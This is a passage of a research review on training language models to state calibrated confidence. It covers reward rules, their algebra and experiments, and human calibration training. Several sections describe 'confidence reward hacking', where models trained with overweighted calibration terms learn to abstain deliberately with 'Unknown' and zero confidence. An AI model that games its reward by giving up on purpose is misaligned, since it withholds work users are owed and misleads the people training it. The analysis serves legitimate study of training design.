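Even so, training that rewards only correctness does not always increase calibration error. On five mathematics tests, the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' model rose from 46% to 57%, and the expected calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.44 to 0.37. The model's stated confidence was near 100% from the start, so the rise in accuracy narrowed the gap between them. But its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.61 to 0.53.

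### A reward for being right and knowing it

Damani and colleagues added confidence to the reward, in work they released in July 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, analyzes what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

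The reward for an answer given with full confidence is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The reward for an answer given with zero confidence is 0 either way.

One might worry that a model would give up accuracy to gain calibration. The algebra of the Brier score shows that the best policy does not. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The first part of the reward is then worth p on average, and the squared error costs (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is

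p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the expected reward for a given answer is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the best policy is to give the most likely answer and state its true probability. If one answer is 60% likely to be right and another 30%, stating those probabilities gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming certainty about the better answer gives only 0.20.

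Damani and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for scoring rules with bounded penalties, provided that the reward gives enough weight to correctness. With too little weight, a deliberately wrong answer can earn the highest reward. The proof describes the best policy, but does not guarantee that training will produce it or that the model can tell how likely its answers are to be right.

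### The experiment

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, each with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions, the eight included both paragraphs needed to answer it; for another third, only one; and for the rest, neither. During training, the model wrote 32 outputs for each question. A second experiment used 15,000 math problems with numerical answers.

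Damani and colleagues compared the resulting model with the original model and with one trained only for correctness. The correctness-only model had not been trained to state its confidence, so they added the beginning of a sentence about its confidence to each output and let the model complete it. They also estimated this model's confidence in other ways, including the average probability it gave to the words of its answer and a separate classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

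The table shows results on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each given with both paragraphs needed to answer it, and average results on six unfamiliar sets of questions about trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Method | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Correctness-only training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
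| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| **Six unfamiliar sets** | | | | |
| Original model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Correctness-only training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower with the calibration reward, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. The classifier did almost as well there, but it required a second large model and was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the unfamiliar questions. Training for correctness alone made calibration worse than the original model's only on the unfamiliar sets, where accuracy barely rose. Even with the calibration reward, the calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

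On the mathematics tests, the two kinds of training gave almost the same accuracy (72.9% and 72.7%). The calibration reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, but the classifier reached 0.78. The model's analyses of its mathematics were often generic. When Damani and colleagues first trained it on 500 analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, AUROC rose to 0.78. On unfamiliar questions, however, this extra training sometimes led the model to replace a right answer it had found with an unrelated number. Accuracy on these questions was 44%, and adding one line of instructions brought it back to 50%.

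### How much of the gain is discrimination?

Most of the improvement on HotpotQA required no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 62.1% of answers right and always states 62.1% confidence has a Brier score of 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235. The calibration reward lowered the score from 0.37 to 0.21, so about five-sixths of the gain could have come from stating that same confidence for every answer. The other sixth reflects an ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

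This split describes the score, not what the model learned to do. The model's stated confidences covered the whole range from 0% to 100%, with many between 40% and 80%, and its more confident answers were more often right. But a Brier score of 0.21 alone is not evidence of much insight into individual questions, because stating 62% every time would score almost as well.

The model trained with the calibration reward was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones on 500 test questions that had paragraphs missing, as in training, than on the complete questions. Its AUROC was 0.80 and its Brier score 0.19, compared with 0.50 and 0.54 for correctness-only training. Always stating a confidence of 44.4%, the model's accuracy, would have given a Brier score of 0.247, so discrimination lowered the Brier score by about 0.057, more than twice as much as on the complete questions.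 A missing paragraph is a clue that the answer may be wrong, and the model had many chances to learn to use that clue in training.

On the six unfamiliar sets, a model that always stated its overall hit rate of 56% would have scored about 0.25, so the trained model's score of 0.21 shows some ability to tell easy questions from hard ones. Stating the right hit rate for each set would have scored about 0.17, and the trained model did better than that only on the trivia set. It could not have known those hit rates in advance, but the comparison shows that much of its remaining error came from average confidence that didn't match the hit rate on each set.

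The model trained only for correctness may already have had some ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, its word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the confidence stated by the model trained with the calibration reward. The reward could have produced its gain there by teaching the model to report information it already had. This explanation is weaker for the questions with missing paragraphs, where the AUROC was 0.61 for word probabilities and 0.80 for stated confidence, and for the unfamiliar datasets, where it was 0.60 and 0.68.

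The effort of analyzing uncertainty also contributed. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip this analysis, its outputs shrank from 249 to 113 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its Brier score on HotpotQA rose from 0.21 to 0.23, barely better than giving every answer the same confidence. The model had always been trained with the analysis, though, so one trained without it might do better. The analysis helped little without the calibration reward, since asking the correctness-only model to examine its uncertainty in the same way reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

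The discrimination gain on HotpotQA did not carry over fully to other models. With OLMo-2-7B, the calibration reward reduced calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09, but the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than a constant confidence would give. With Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and the Brier score of 0.28 was worse than the 0.24 for a constant confidence. Both models improved more on unfamiliar questions, where Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.71.

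### When the reward costs accuracy

Other researchers who reran the method sometimes found a larger loss of accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics in *RL-ARC*, and Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and programming. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of each team's proposed alternative.

| Researchers and model | Test | Correctness-only | Damani's reward | Alternative |
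|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Six mathematics sets | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | The same | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Llama-8B | The same | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 (easier) | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| The same | AIME 2024 (hard) | 40.0% | 32.8% | 41.6% |
| The same | HumanEval+ (easier code) | 94.4% | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| The same | LiveCodeBench v5 (hard code) | 32.0% | 26.7% | 31.4% |

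In Ma and colleagues' results, accuracy falls mainly on hard problems. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, each of which the model answered eight times, so the drop from 40.0% to 32.8% amounts to about two problems. The similar drop on hard programming tasks makes the pattern more believable.

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration must conflict while a model is overconfident, but their proof holds fixed the accuracy that confidence is supposed to match. They reason that if a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, making right answers more common raises its average confidence, whereas better calibration requires lowering it. Suppose the model has 95% confidence in right answers and 90% in wrong ones, and training raises its accuracy from 40% to 60%. Its average confidence rises from 92% to 93%, but its overconfidence falls from 52 percentage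 points to 33. Making right answers more common cannot raise average confidence faster than accuracy, so the argument does not show that becoming more accurate harms calibration.

The reward formula suggests another reason for losses on hard problems. At a stated confidence of q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, a difference of 2q. A model that honestly states 5% confidence on a hard problem gets only 0.10 more for solving it than for failing, compared with 1 more under correctness-only training, so the rare successes it could learn from stand out less. Many training programs rescale rewards within each group of answers, which restores the size of the difference but also magnifies the effect of chance variation in stated confidence. This explanation fits the pattern by difficulty, but neither team tested it.

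Ma and colleagues' alternative avoids both problems by using a correctness reward that adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning and the answer, and a confidence reward that adjusts only the probability of the confidence number. When they combined the two rewards, average accuracy over five mathematics tests fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.26.

The confidence reward compares the model's stated confidence with a target that combines whether this answer was right and what share of the model's eight attempts at the question were right. When the target was the share alone, the reward did not distinguish between good and bad attempts at the same problem, and calibration error on the 2025 AIME was 0.43 instead of 0.13 with the combined target. When the target was the single outcome alone, AUROC was 0.72 instead of 0.95. The penalty is the absolute gap between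 the stated confidence and the target. This is not a proper scoring rule, which the paper's theorem about the best confidence assumes, so the good calibration is an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

Lee and Lee keep Damani and colleagues' reward but also ask the model how confident it is in its reasoning. If the answer is right, they penalize the squared difference between this confidence and the model's confidence in its answer. If the answer is wrong, they penalize the square of its confidence in the reasoning. On the mathematics tests, these penalties reduced calibration error from 0.22 with Damani and colleagues' reward alone to 0.18 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.16 to 0.15 for Qwen3-8B.

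The added penalties also give the model an incentive to understate its confidence. If both penalties have weight λ and the model chooses its two confidences freely, the confidence that maximizes its reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p/(1 + λp(1 − p)), which is below p. With λ = 0.5, a model should state about 54% for an answer that is 60% likely to be correct. Understatement helps an overconfident model, which could explain why Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.20 to 0.16 while its AUROC stayed at 0.54. Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69, so understatement probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

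### Rewarding agreement instead of a stated number

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) calculate a model's confidence from how much its answers agree, rather than having the model state a number. They sample 16 answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate confidence from how concentrated the answers are in those groups. Confidence is 1 if all the answers agree and 0.25 if they divide evenly among four meanings.

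The training reward makes agreement among the model's attempts more informative. Besides the usual reward for correctness, a right answer earns a bonus equal to the share of the model's other attempts that agree with it, and a wrong answer earns a bonus equal to the share that disagree. The model learns to give the same answer consistently when it is right and to vary its answers when it is wrong. This reward changes the answers themselves, unlike one that changes only the model's stated confidence.

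Yu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of questions, mostly without supporting paragraphs. For Qwen2.5-7B, average calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. On HotpotQA, the three models gained about 70% as much accuracy as they did when trained only for correctness. The method needs many samples per question and another model to judge which answers agree.

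With Damani and colleagues' reward, the same Qwen model had an average calibration error of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.70. Yu and colleagues say that under this reward, the model's confidence drifts toward a nearly constant value equal to its average accuracy. Their figures don't fit that description well, since constant confidence at that level would give a calibration error near zero and an AUROC near 0.5. Ma and colleagues report that stated confidence collapsed toward the extremes, and Damani and colleagues found it spread over the whole range. The three teams used different training questions and tests, so the reward may not produce a single pattern.

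The comparison is also uneven. The model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward had paragraphs to read during training but had to answer from memory when tested. When Yu and colleagues supplied the paragraphs, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.24 to 0.12. They also compared this model's confidence with whether a single answer was right, but compared confidence based on agreement with whether at least half of the 16 answers were right, which may be easier to predict.

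The same problem affects their results for larger models. With Damani and colleagues' reward, average calibration error was 0.34 for a model with 14 billion parameters and 0.41 for one with 32 billion. The reward may work less well in larger models, or larger models may adapt less well to losing the paragraphs. Models trained with this reward were more accurate than those trained only for correctness (44% against 41% at 14 billion parameters, and 46% against 44% at 32 billion), but only the models trained with this reward were allowed to reason before answering. The agreement reward gave calibration errors of 0.15 and 0.13, although the researchers had to weaken it for the 14-billion-parameter model to protect accuracy.

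With paragraphs available, even correctness-only training gave good calibration by this measure, with an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA. The agreement reward reduced that only to 0.06. Damani and colleagues found an error of 0.37 in the stated confidence of a closely related model after the same kind of training. The tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that agreement among a model's answers can show which ones to doubt even when its stated confidence is total for every answer.

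A model can also state several answers at once, with a probability for each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for the number of right answers in a set, minus the average squared error of those probabilities. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, a model trained this way found 0.77 right diagnoses per set of three, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with the single-answer reward. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the other model.

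## Reward rules that teach a model to answer wrongly

A model trained only for calibration can get a perfect score by answering every question with "Unknown" and stating zero confidence, because the answer is always wrong. If the reward consists only of a Brier penalty, this model gets 0, the highest possible reward, while a model that states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time loses 0.09 on average. People paid to predict their own recall can exploit the payment in a similar way by forgetting words on purpose.

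Damani and colleagues closed this loophole by adding a reward for correctness. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which reward rules close it and which leave it open, and trained small models with both kinds. They call the failure confidence reward hacking. It doesn't require a model to plan anything, because training produces more "Unknown" answers if "Unknown" receives a higher reward than a real attempt.

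A rule proven to reward calibration may still teach a model to answer wrongly. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a betting rule to train a medical model's confidence. Under this rule, a wrong answer earns the most when the stated confidence is low. The rule's inventors proved that the best policy is perfectly calibrated. But a model that always answers wrongly with zero confidence is also perfectly calibrated, so something else in the training has to reward right answers.

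### How much weight calibration can have

Suppose a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being right. Let k be the weight on the squared error. The reward is 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and −kc² for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues used k = 1. The expected reward is

p[1 − k(1 − c)²] − (1 − p)kc² = p − kp(1 − p) − k(c − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, honesty (c = p) is the best report for a given answer. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then

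p − kp(1 − p) = p[1 − k(1 − p)].

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0. An honest attempt has a lower expected reward than this whenever p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, this applies to any question the model has less than an even chance of getting right. With k = 1, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p², which is never negative.

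| Chance of being right | Honest reward, k = 1 | Honest reward, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 |

With k = 2, the average reward for honestly stated confidence is lowest at 25% accuracy. Below that point, even a small loss of accuracy raises the reward if stated confidence falls with it. Between 25% and 50%, a slightly worse attempt earns less, but giving up completely earns more. Training can still teach the model to give up on these questions because it compares whole outputs. If one of a model's eight attempts at a question it gets right 40% of the time is "Unknown" with zero confidence, that attempt earns 0 while honest attempts average −0.08, so training immediately reinforces it.

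### The general conditions

Tan and colleagues consider any rule that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where both change smoothly with confidence. They prove that such a rule rewards both honesty and best effort exactly when it meets three conditions:

- c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0 at every confidence c. If c is the true probability, a small change in the report then gains as much when the answer is right as it loses when the answer is wrong, on average.
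- f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases.
- f(0) ≥ g(0), so that at the lowest confidence a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. (If the rule is undefined at zero, the condition applies to the limit.)

They write the first two conditions with a single function, h(c) = f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c, which must never be positive. If h is always negative, only the honest report maximizes expected reward. If h is always zero, as in correctness-only training, every report has the same expected reward.

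The third condition prevents deliberate failure. The expected reward for honestly reporting confidence p is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and the first condition makes its slope f(p) − g(p). Becoming more accurate therefore raises the expected reward as long as right answers earn more than wrong ones at the same confidence. The second condition means that the gap between these two rewards never shrinks as confidence rises, so it only needs to be checked at zero confidence.

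For the squared-error rule, the gap at zero confidence is 1 − k, so the limit is k = 1. A logarithmic rule that gives 1 + k ln(c) for a right answer and k ln(1 − c) for a wrong one fails for every positive k, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. Damani and colleagues had already warned that the logarithmic rule does not reward correctness. Tan and colleagues show that the rule is safe if the model cannot state confidences very close to zero and k is small enough. The lowest confidence in their experiments was 1/202, for which k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, is safe.

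The rule with k = 1 only just passes, since a right answer with zero confidence gets the same reward as a wrong one. Weihao Xuan and colleagues suggest in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) that this lack of a margin may make learning depend too much on the training questions. They also try k = 1/3 and a rule that gives a reward of at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. However, setting k to 1/3 reduces the penalty for misstating confidence to a third of its size.

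### Three small models and four sets of questions

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K) and two versions of HotpotQA. The modified version, like Damani and colleagues' training questions, was missing some of the relevant paragraphs. A question was easy if both of its relevant paragraphs remained, medium if one did, and hard if neither did. They also trained Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K and the modified HotpotQA, and Gemma 4 E2B on the modified HotpotQA only. Abstaining counted as a wrong answer.

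The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on test questions.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 16.3% | 43.6% | 27.9% |
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 42.0% |
| Squared error, k = 1 | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 41.7% |
| Squared error, k = 2 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 28.6% |
| Logarithmic, k = 1 | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 9.5% |
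| Logarithmic, k = 0.19 | 66.6% | 43.3% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The logarithmic rule without a correctness reward also reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four sets. The two rules with too much weight on calibration did so only on DeepMath-103K. On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy was lower with k = 2 than with correctness-only training: 53% versus 63% on easy questions, 23% versus 43% on medium ones and 10% versus 21% on hard ones.

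Tan and colleagues picked three questions to illustrate how the model was failing at the last step of training. It answered the first all eight times, with 60% or 70% confidence. On the second, it gave up six times with zero confidence and answered "Hog" the other two times, with 60% or 70% confidence. On the third, it gave up all eight times with zero confidence, giving outputs such as "Unknown" or "Not provided".

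The other two models also abstained more often on harder questions. With k = 2, Qwen3-4B abstained on 3% of easy questions, 32% of medium ones and 53% of hard ones, according to another model that judged its answers. After correctness-only training, it abstained on 0.2%, 2% and 6%. Gemma abstained on 67% of hard questions with k = 2 and on 0.3% after correctness-only training.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is for. When both relevant paragraphs are missing, "Not enough information" is a reasonable answer, and many users would prefer it to a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right. A designer can choose the confidence level below which abstaining earns more reward than answering. But k = 2 sets this level at 50% whether or not the designer wants it, and the effect is easy to miss because it comes from a term meant to improve calibration.

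### Why the failure appears on some datasets

In theory, a model earns more reward by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. BigMath also contains many such questions. After correctness-only training, Qwen2.5-3B solved only 32% of the hardest third of BigMath, yet setting k = 2 left that figure unchanged. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the failure occurs.

One possible explanation is that a model can give up selectively only if it can recognize which questions to give up on. If it can't, it does best by either trying every question or giving up on all of them, depending on the average reward for trying. With k = 2, an honest model that can't tell its questions apart gets an average reward of 0.23 if it is right 67% of the time, as on BigMath, so trying is better than giving up. The same is true of the original HotpotQA, at 66%. On DeepMath-103K, correctness-only training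 reached only 42% accuracy. At that accuracy, the average reward for trying is −0.06, so such a model does best by giving up on every question. Average accuracy is just as low on the modified HotpotQA, but there the model can see when a paragraph is missing. It could keep answering the questions that still had their paragraphs and give up on many of the others.

Qwen3-4B's results on DeepMath-103K fit this account. The model was better at mathematics, and it reached 69% with k = 2 and 79% with the logarithmic rule while hardly ever abstaining.

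But before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B was on the wrong side of the threshold on all four datasets. It was right less than half the time and very overconfident, so at first giving up would have earned more reward than trying, even on BigMath. Its accuracy on BigMath must have risen before giving up could take over. The model may have had less to learn there, because changing only the prompt and output format raised the original model's accuracy from 25% to 56% on BigMath, but only from 18% to 32% on DeepMath-103K. Recording accuracy and abstentions at each training step would help to test this.

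With the logarithmic rule at k = 1, giving up earns more reward than trying on any question with less than about a 65% chance of success, so this rule should do more harm than squared error with k = 2. It did in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B on the modified HotpotQA, but not in Gemma. Gemma kept answering under the logarithmic rule, with accuracies of 66%, 41% and 18% on easy, medium and hard questions, while squared error with k = 2 brought them down to 61%, 22% and 7%. The results appear to come from one run of each combination, so chance could explain this difference.

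### Proper rules that lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence

Rules that reward both honesty and effort can still differ in how they penalize mistakes. The squared-error rule with k = 1 penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points as much as understating it by 20. Tan and colleagues built a family of rules that penalize one of these mistakes more than the other. Their Overconfidence-k rules, where k sets the shape of the rule rather than the squared-error weight, penalize understatement more and approach correctness-only training as k grows. Their Underconfidence-k rules penalize overstatement more and approach the Brier-log hybrid. The hybrid's reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so it penalizes confident errors very heavily.

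The middle columns of the table show the penalty for a misstatement when the true probability is 60%. The last three show Qwen2.5-3B's overconfidence after training, in percentage points; negative values mean underconfidence.

| Rule | Cost of saying 80% | Cost of saying 40% | BigMath | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 32 | 55 | 33 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 18 | 23 | 33 |
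| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Squared error, k = 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 | −4 | 6 | 11 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 | 1 | 5 | 11 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the trained models tend to err in the direction their rule penalizes less. The broad trend supports this, but most of the change comes between correctness-only training and Overconfidence-4, where the penalties for both overstating and understating confidence become much larger. Overconfidence-1000 barely penalizes either, so its models could be overconfident more because the penalties are weak than because they are unequal. From Overconfidence-4 onward, the differences are small and irregular. Even the rules that penalize overstatement most left the model 11 points overconfident on HotpotQA.

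Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. With k = 1, the model was only 2 points overconfident on BigMath as a whole, but 9 points underconfident on the easiest third and 19 points overconfident on the hardest third.

### When training stops short of the best policy

A model that found the best policy would have the same accuracy under any of these safe rules, and calibrated confidence under all of them except correctness-only training. In practice, Qwen2.5-3B reached 42.9% accuracy on DeepMath-103K with Overconfidence-4 but only 26.4% with the Brier-log hybrid, although neither rule rewards answering wrongly on purpose.

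Tan and colleagues attribute the slower learning toward the underconfident end to the model's initial overconfidence. A harsh penalty for confident errors favors low-confidence outputs, which are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from. The hybrid also gives little reward for improving on hard questions. If a model's stated confidence matches its chance of success, raising that chance from 20% to 30% adds 0.10 to its expected reward under correctness-only training, 0.05 under squared error with k = 1, and only 0.03 under the hybrid.

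The guarantee for k = 1 also assumes that the model reports its confidence honestly. The expected reward with k = 1 is c(2p − c), which is negative whenever the stated confidence c is more than twice the true probability p of being correct. An overconfident model can therefore earn more by giving up, even under this rule. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B's answers on BigMath would have earned an average of −0.43, while "Unknown" with zero confidence would have earned almost exactly 0. Trying to answer with lower confidence would have earned more than either, but a model can learn this only by producing such outputs.

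Qwen3-4B may show a mild form of this problem. Before training, it abstained on 27% of the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA. Correctness-only training reduced this to 6%, while training with the safe rule (k = 1) reduced it only to 25%.

In three training runs on the modified HotpotQA, including one with k = 1, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence settled near 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. In one output, the model named the right television company, explained that the answer came directly from one of the paragraphs, and stated a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues think the model mistook the 0-to-100 scale for a 0-to-10 scale, and that the reward reinforced this error.

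This is plausible for k = 1. The model's initial answers earned an average of −0.23. At the same accuracy of 28%, always stating 10% earns about 0.05 and always stating 28% earns 0.08, so the misreading brought most of the available gain at once. The misreading cannot explain why the correctness-only run drifted to the same value, because confidence did not affect the reward in that run. The researchers repeated the three runs, mostly without the problem, and reported the new results, so the published comparison makes these rules look more dependable than they were on the first attempt.

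Tan and colleagues trained two Llama models on BigMath, and accuracy rose and then collapsed under both safe and unsafe rules. They attribute the collapse mainly to the training algorithm rather than the reward rule.

The choice of scoring rule may also matter less when the reward does not train the model's answers. In *REHEARSE* (2025), models play a game that scores their confidence, and the record of the game is added to the prompt for later questions. Replacing the logarithmic rule with another proper rule changed calibration only marginally in tests of two models on two datasets, with each combination repeated five times. The scores only enter the prompt, so a high score for a wrong answer does not automatically make wrong answers more likely.

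## Whether trained calibration carries over to new questions, in people and in models

Training for calibration is of limited use if the improvement disappears when the questions change. Psychologists tested for this in people by giving them feedback on their confidence. The closest equivalent for a language model is fine-tuning it on examples of the confidence it should have stated.

### What people learn from feedback

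*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports two experiments that trained people to state better-calibrated probabilities. In the longer one, people completed 11 sessions of 200 judgments each. For each judgment, they chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and stated the probability that their choice was right. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes the feedback in that experiment. After each session, people received a graph of their calibration and figures such as their Brier score, and discussed them for five to ten minutes.

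Two experiments trained a total of 24 people in calibration. In one, almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The other had only three sessions and found the same pattern. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that average overconfidence among 12 of the 24 fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0.

The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Koriat and colleagues infer from the speed of the learning that people had simply adjusted the numbers they reported. But they doubt that this fully explains the improvement, because it did not carry over to tasks that had the same response format but different content. This argument is weaker than it seems, because people can habitually lower their reported confidence by a few points on any topic, but doing so improves calibration only where they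 are overconfident by about that much.

Koriat and colleagues suspected that some overconfidence arises when people look for evidence that supports the answer they prefer. They had 68 people answer ten questions in the usual way and ten more after writing down reasons for and against each answer. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8 without any feedback. In a follow-up, people wrote one reason for their answer, one against it, or one of each. Calibration improved significantly only among those who wrote just a reason against, and their overconfidence fell less than in the first study, from 7.4 points to 5.2. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but looking for a reason one might be wrong could work on any topic.

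### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Their confidence rises less than their accuracy as questions get easier.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, tested whether training helps with this. They gave 500 questions to 15 of their trainees, three to twelve months after the training, and to 12 untrained people. They also tested eight people who had read the research on calibration, including themselves. (Six of the trainees had met the questions before but had never learned the answers.)

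| | Untrained | Trained | Had read the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at which over- and underconfidence balance | 78% | 63% | 58% |

Sensitivity to difficulty is the difference in average confidence between easy and hard questions, divided by the difference in accuracy. It is 1 for an ideal judge and 0 for one who is equally confident on both. Accuracy was about 24 points higher on the easy half than on the hard half, so a sensitivity of 0.30 means a confidence gap of only about 7 points.

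The trainees were the best calibrated of the three groups, but no more sensitive to difficulty than untrained people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trainees may have been lucky in how hard their test was. They got 68% right, close to the 67% they had scored in their last training session. The training seems to have lowered their confidence until it suited questions of that difficulty, and on a much easier test they would probably have been underconfident. People who had read the research lowered their confidence even further, and all eight were underconfident.

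Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought insensitivity to difficulty would be hard to overcome. People answering a question judge how easy it is only by how sure they feel, so they have no separate sense of difficulty with which to correct that feeling.

### How much of the effect is a statistical artifact

Researchers can create a hard–easy effect by accident if they call a question easy because most participants got it right. Suppose four people each have a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, and always state 75% confidence. They are calibrated, and no question is harder than any other. By luck, all four will be right on about 32% of the questions. If a researcher labels those questions easy, the four people look 25 points underconfident on easy questions, because their accuracy there is 100%. On the remaining questions their accuracy is 63%, so they look 12 points overconfident.

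To avoid this, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff decided which questions were easy without looking at the answers. For example, many questions asked which of two places had more people, and they assumed these were easier when the populations differed more. The hard–easy effect remained, and even among the untrained, 10 of the 12 people were underconfident on the easy half. The artifact can therefore exaggerate the effect but does not account for all of it.

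Random error in stated confidence creates a related illusion. Suppose half of a judge's answers have a 60% chance of being right and half have an 80% chance, and the judge's stated confidence is randomly 20 points too high or too low. Answers given with 100% confidence will be right 80% of the time, and those given with 40% confidence will be right 60% of the time. The judge looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, although average confidence and accuracy are both 70%. Stone and Opel therefore rely mainly on average confidence minus accuracy, which these errors don't change.

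### Feedback on confidence or lessons in the subject

Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and discrimination improve together. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students stated the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance. One group then received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice, mainly about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another group attended a half-hour lecture on the four periods in the slides, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. All three groups had the same incentive, a $20 prize for each of the three most accurate students.

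The table shows each measure before and after training. Murphy's formula for the Brier score subtracts discrimination, so higher discrimination is better.

| Training | Slides | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | Hard | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Calibration feedback | Easy | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 73% → 75% |
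| Art history lecture | Hard | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Art history lecture | Easy | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 74% → 81% |
| None | Hard | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |
| None | Easy | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 75% → 79% |

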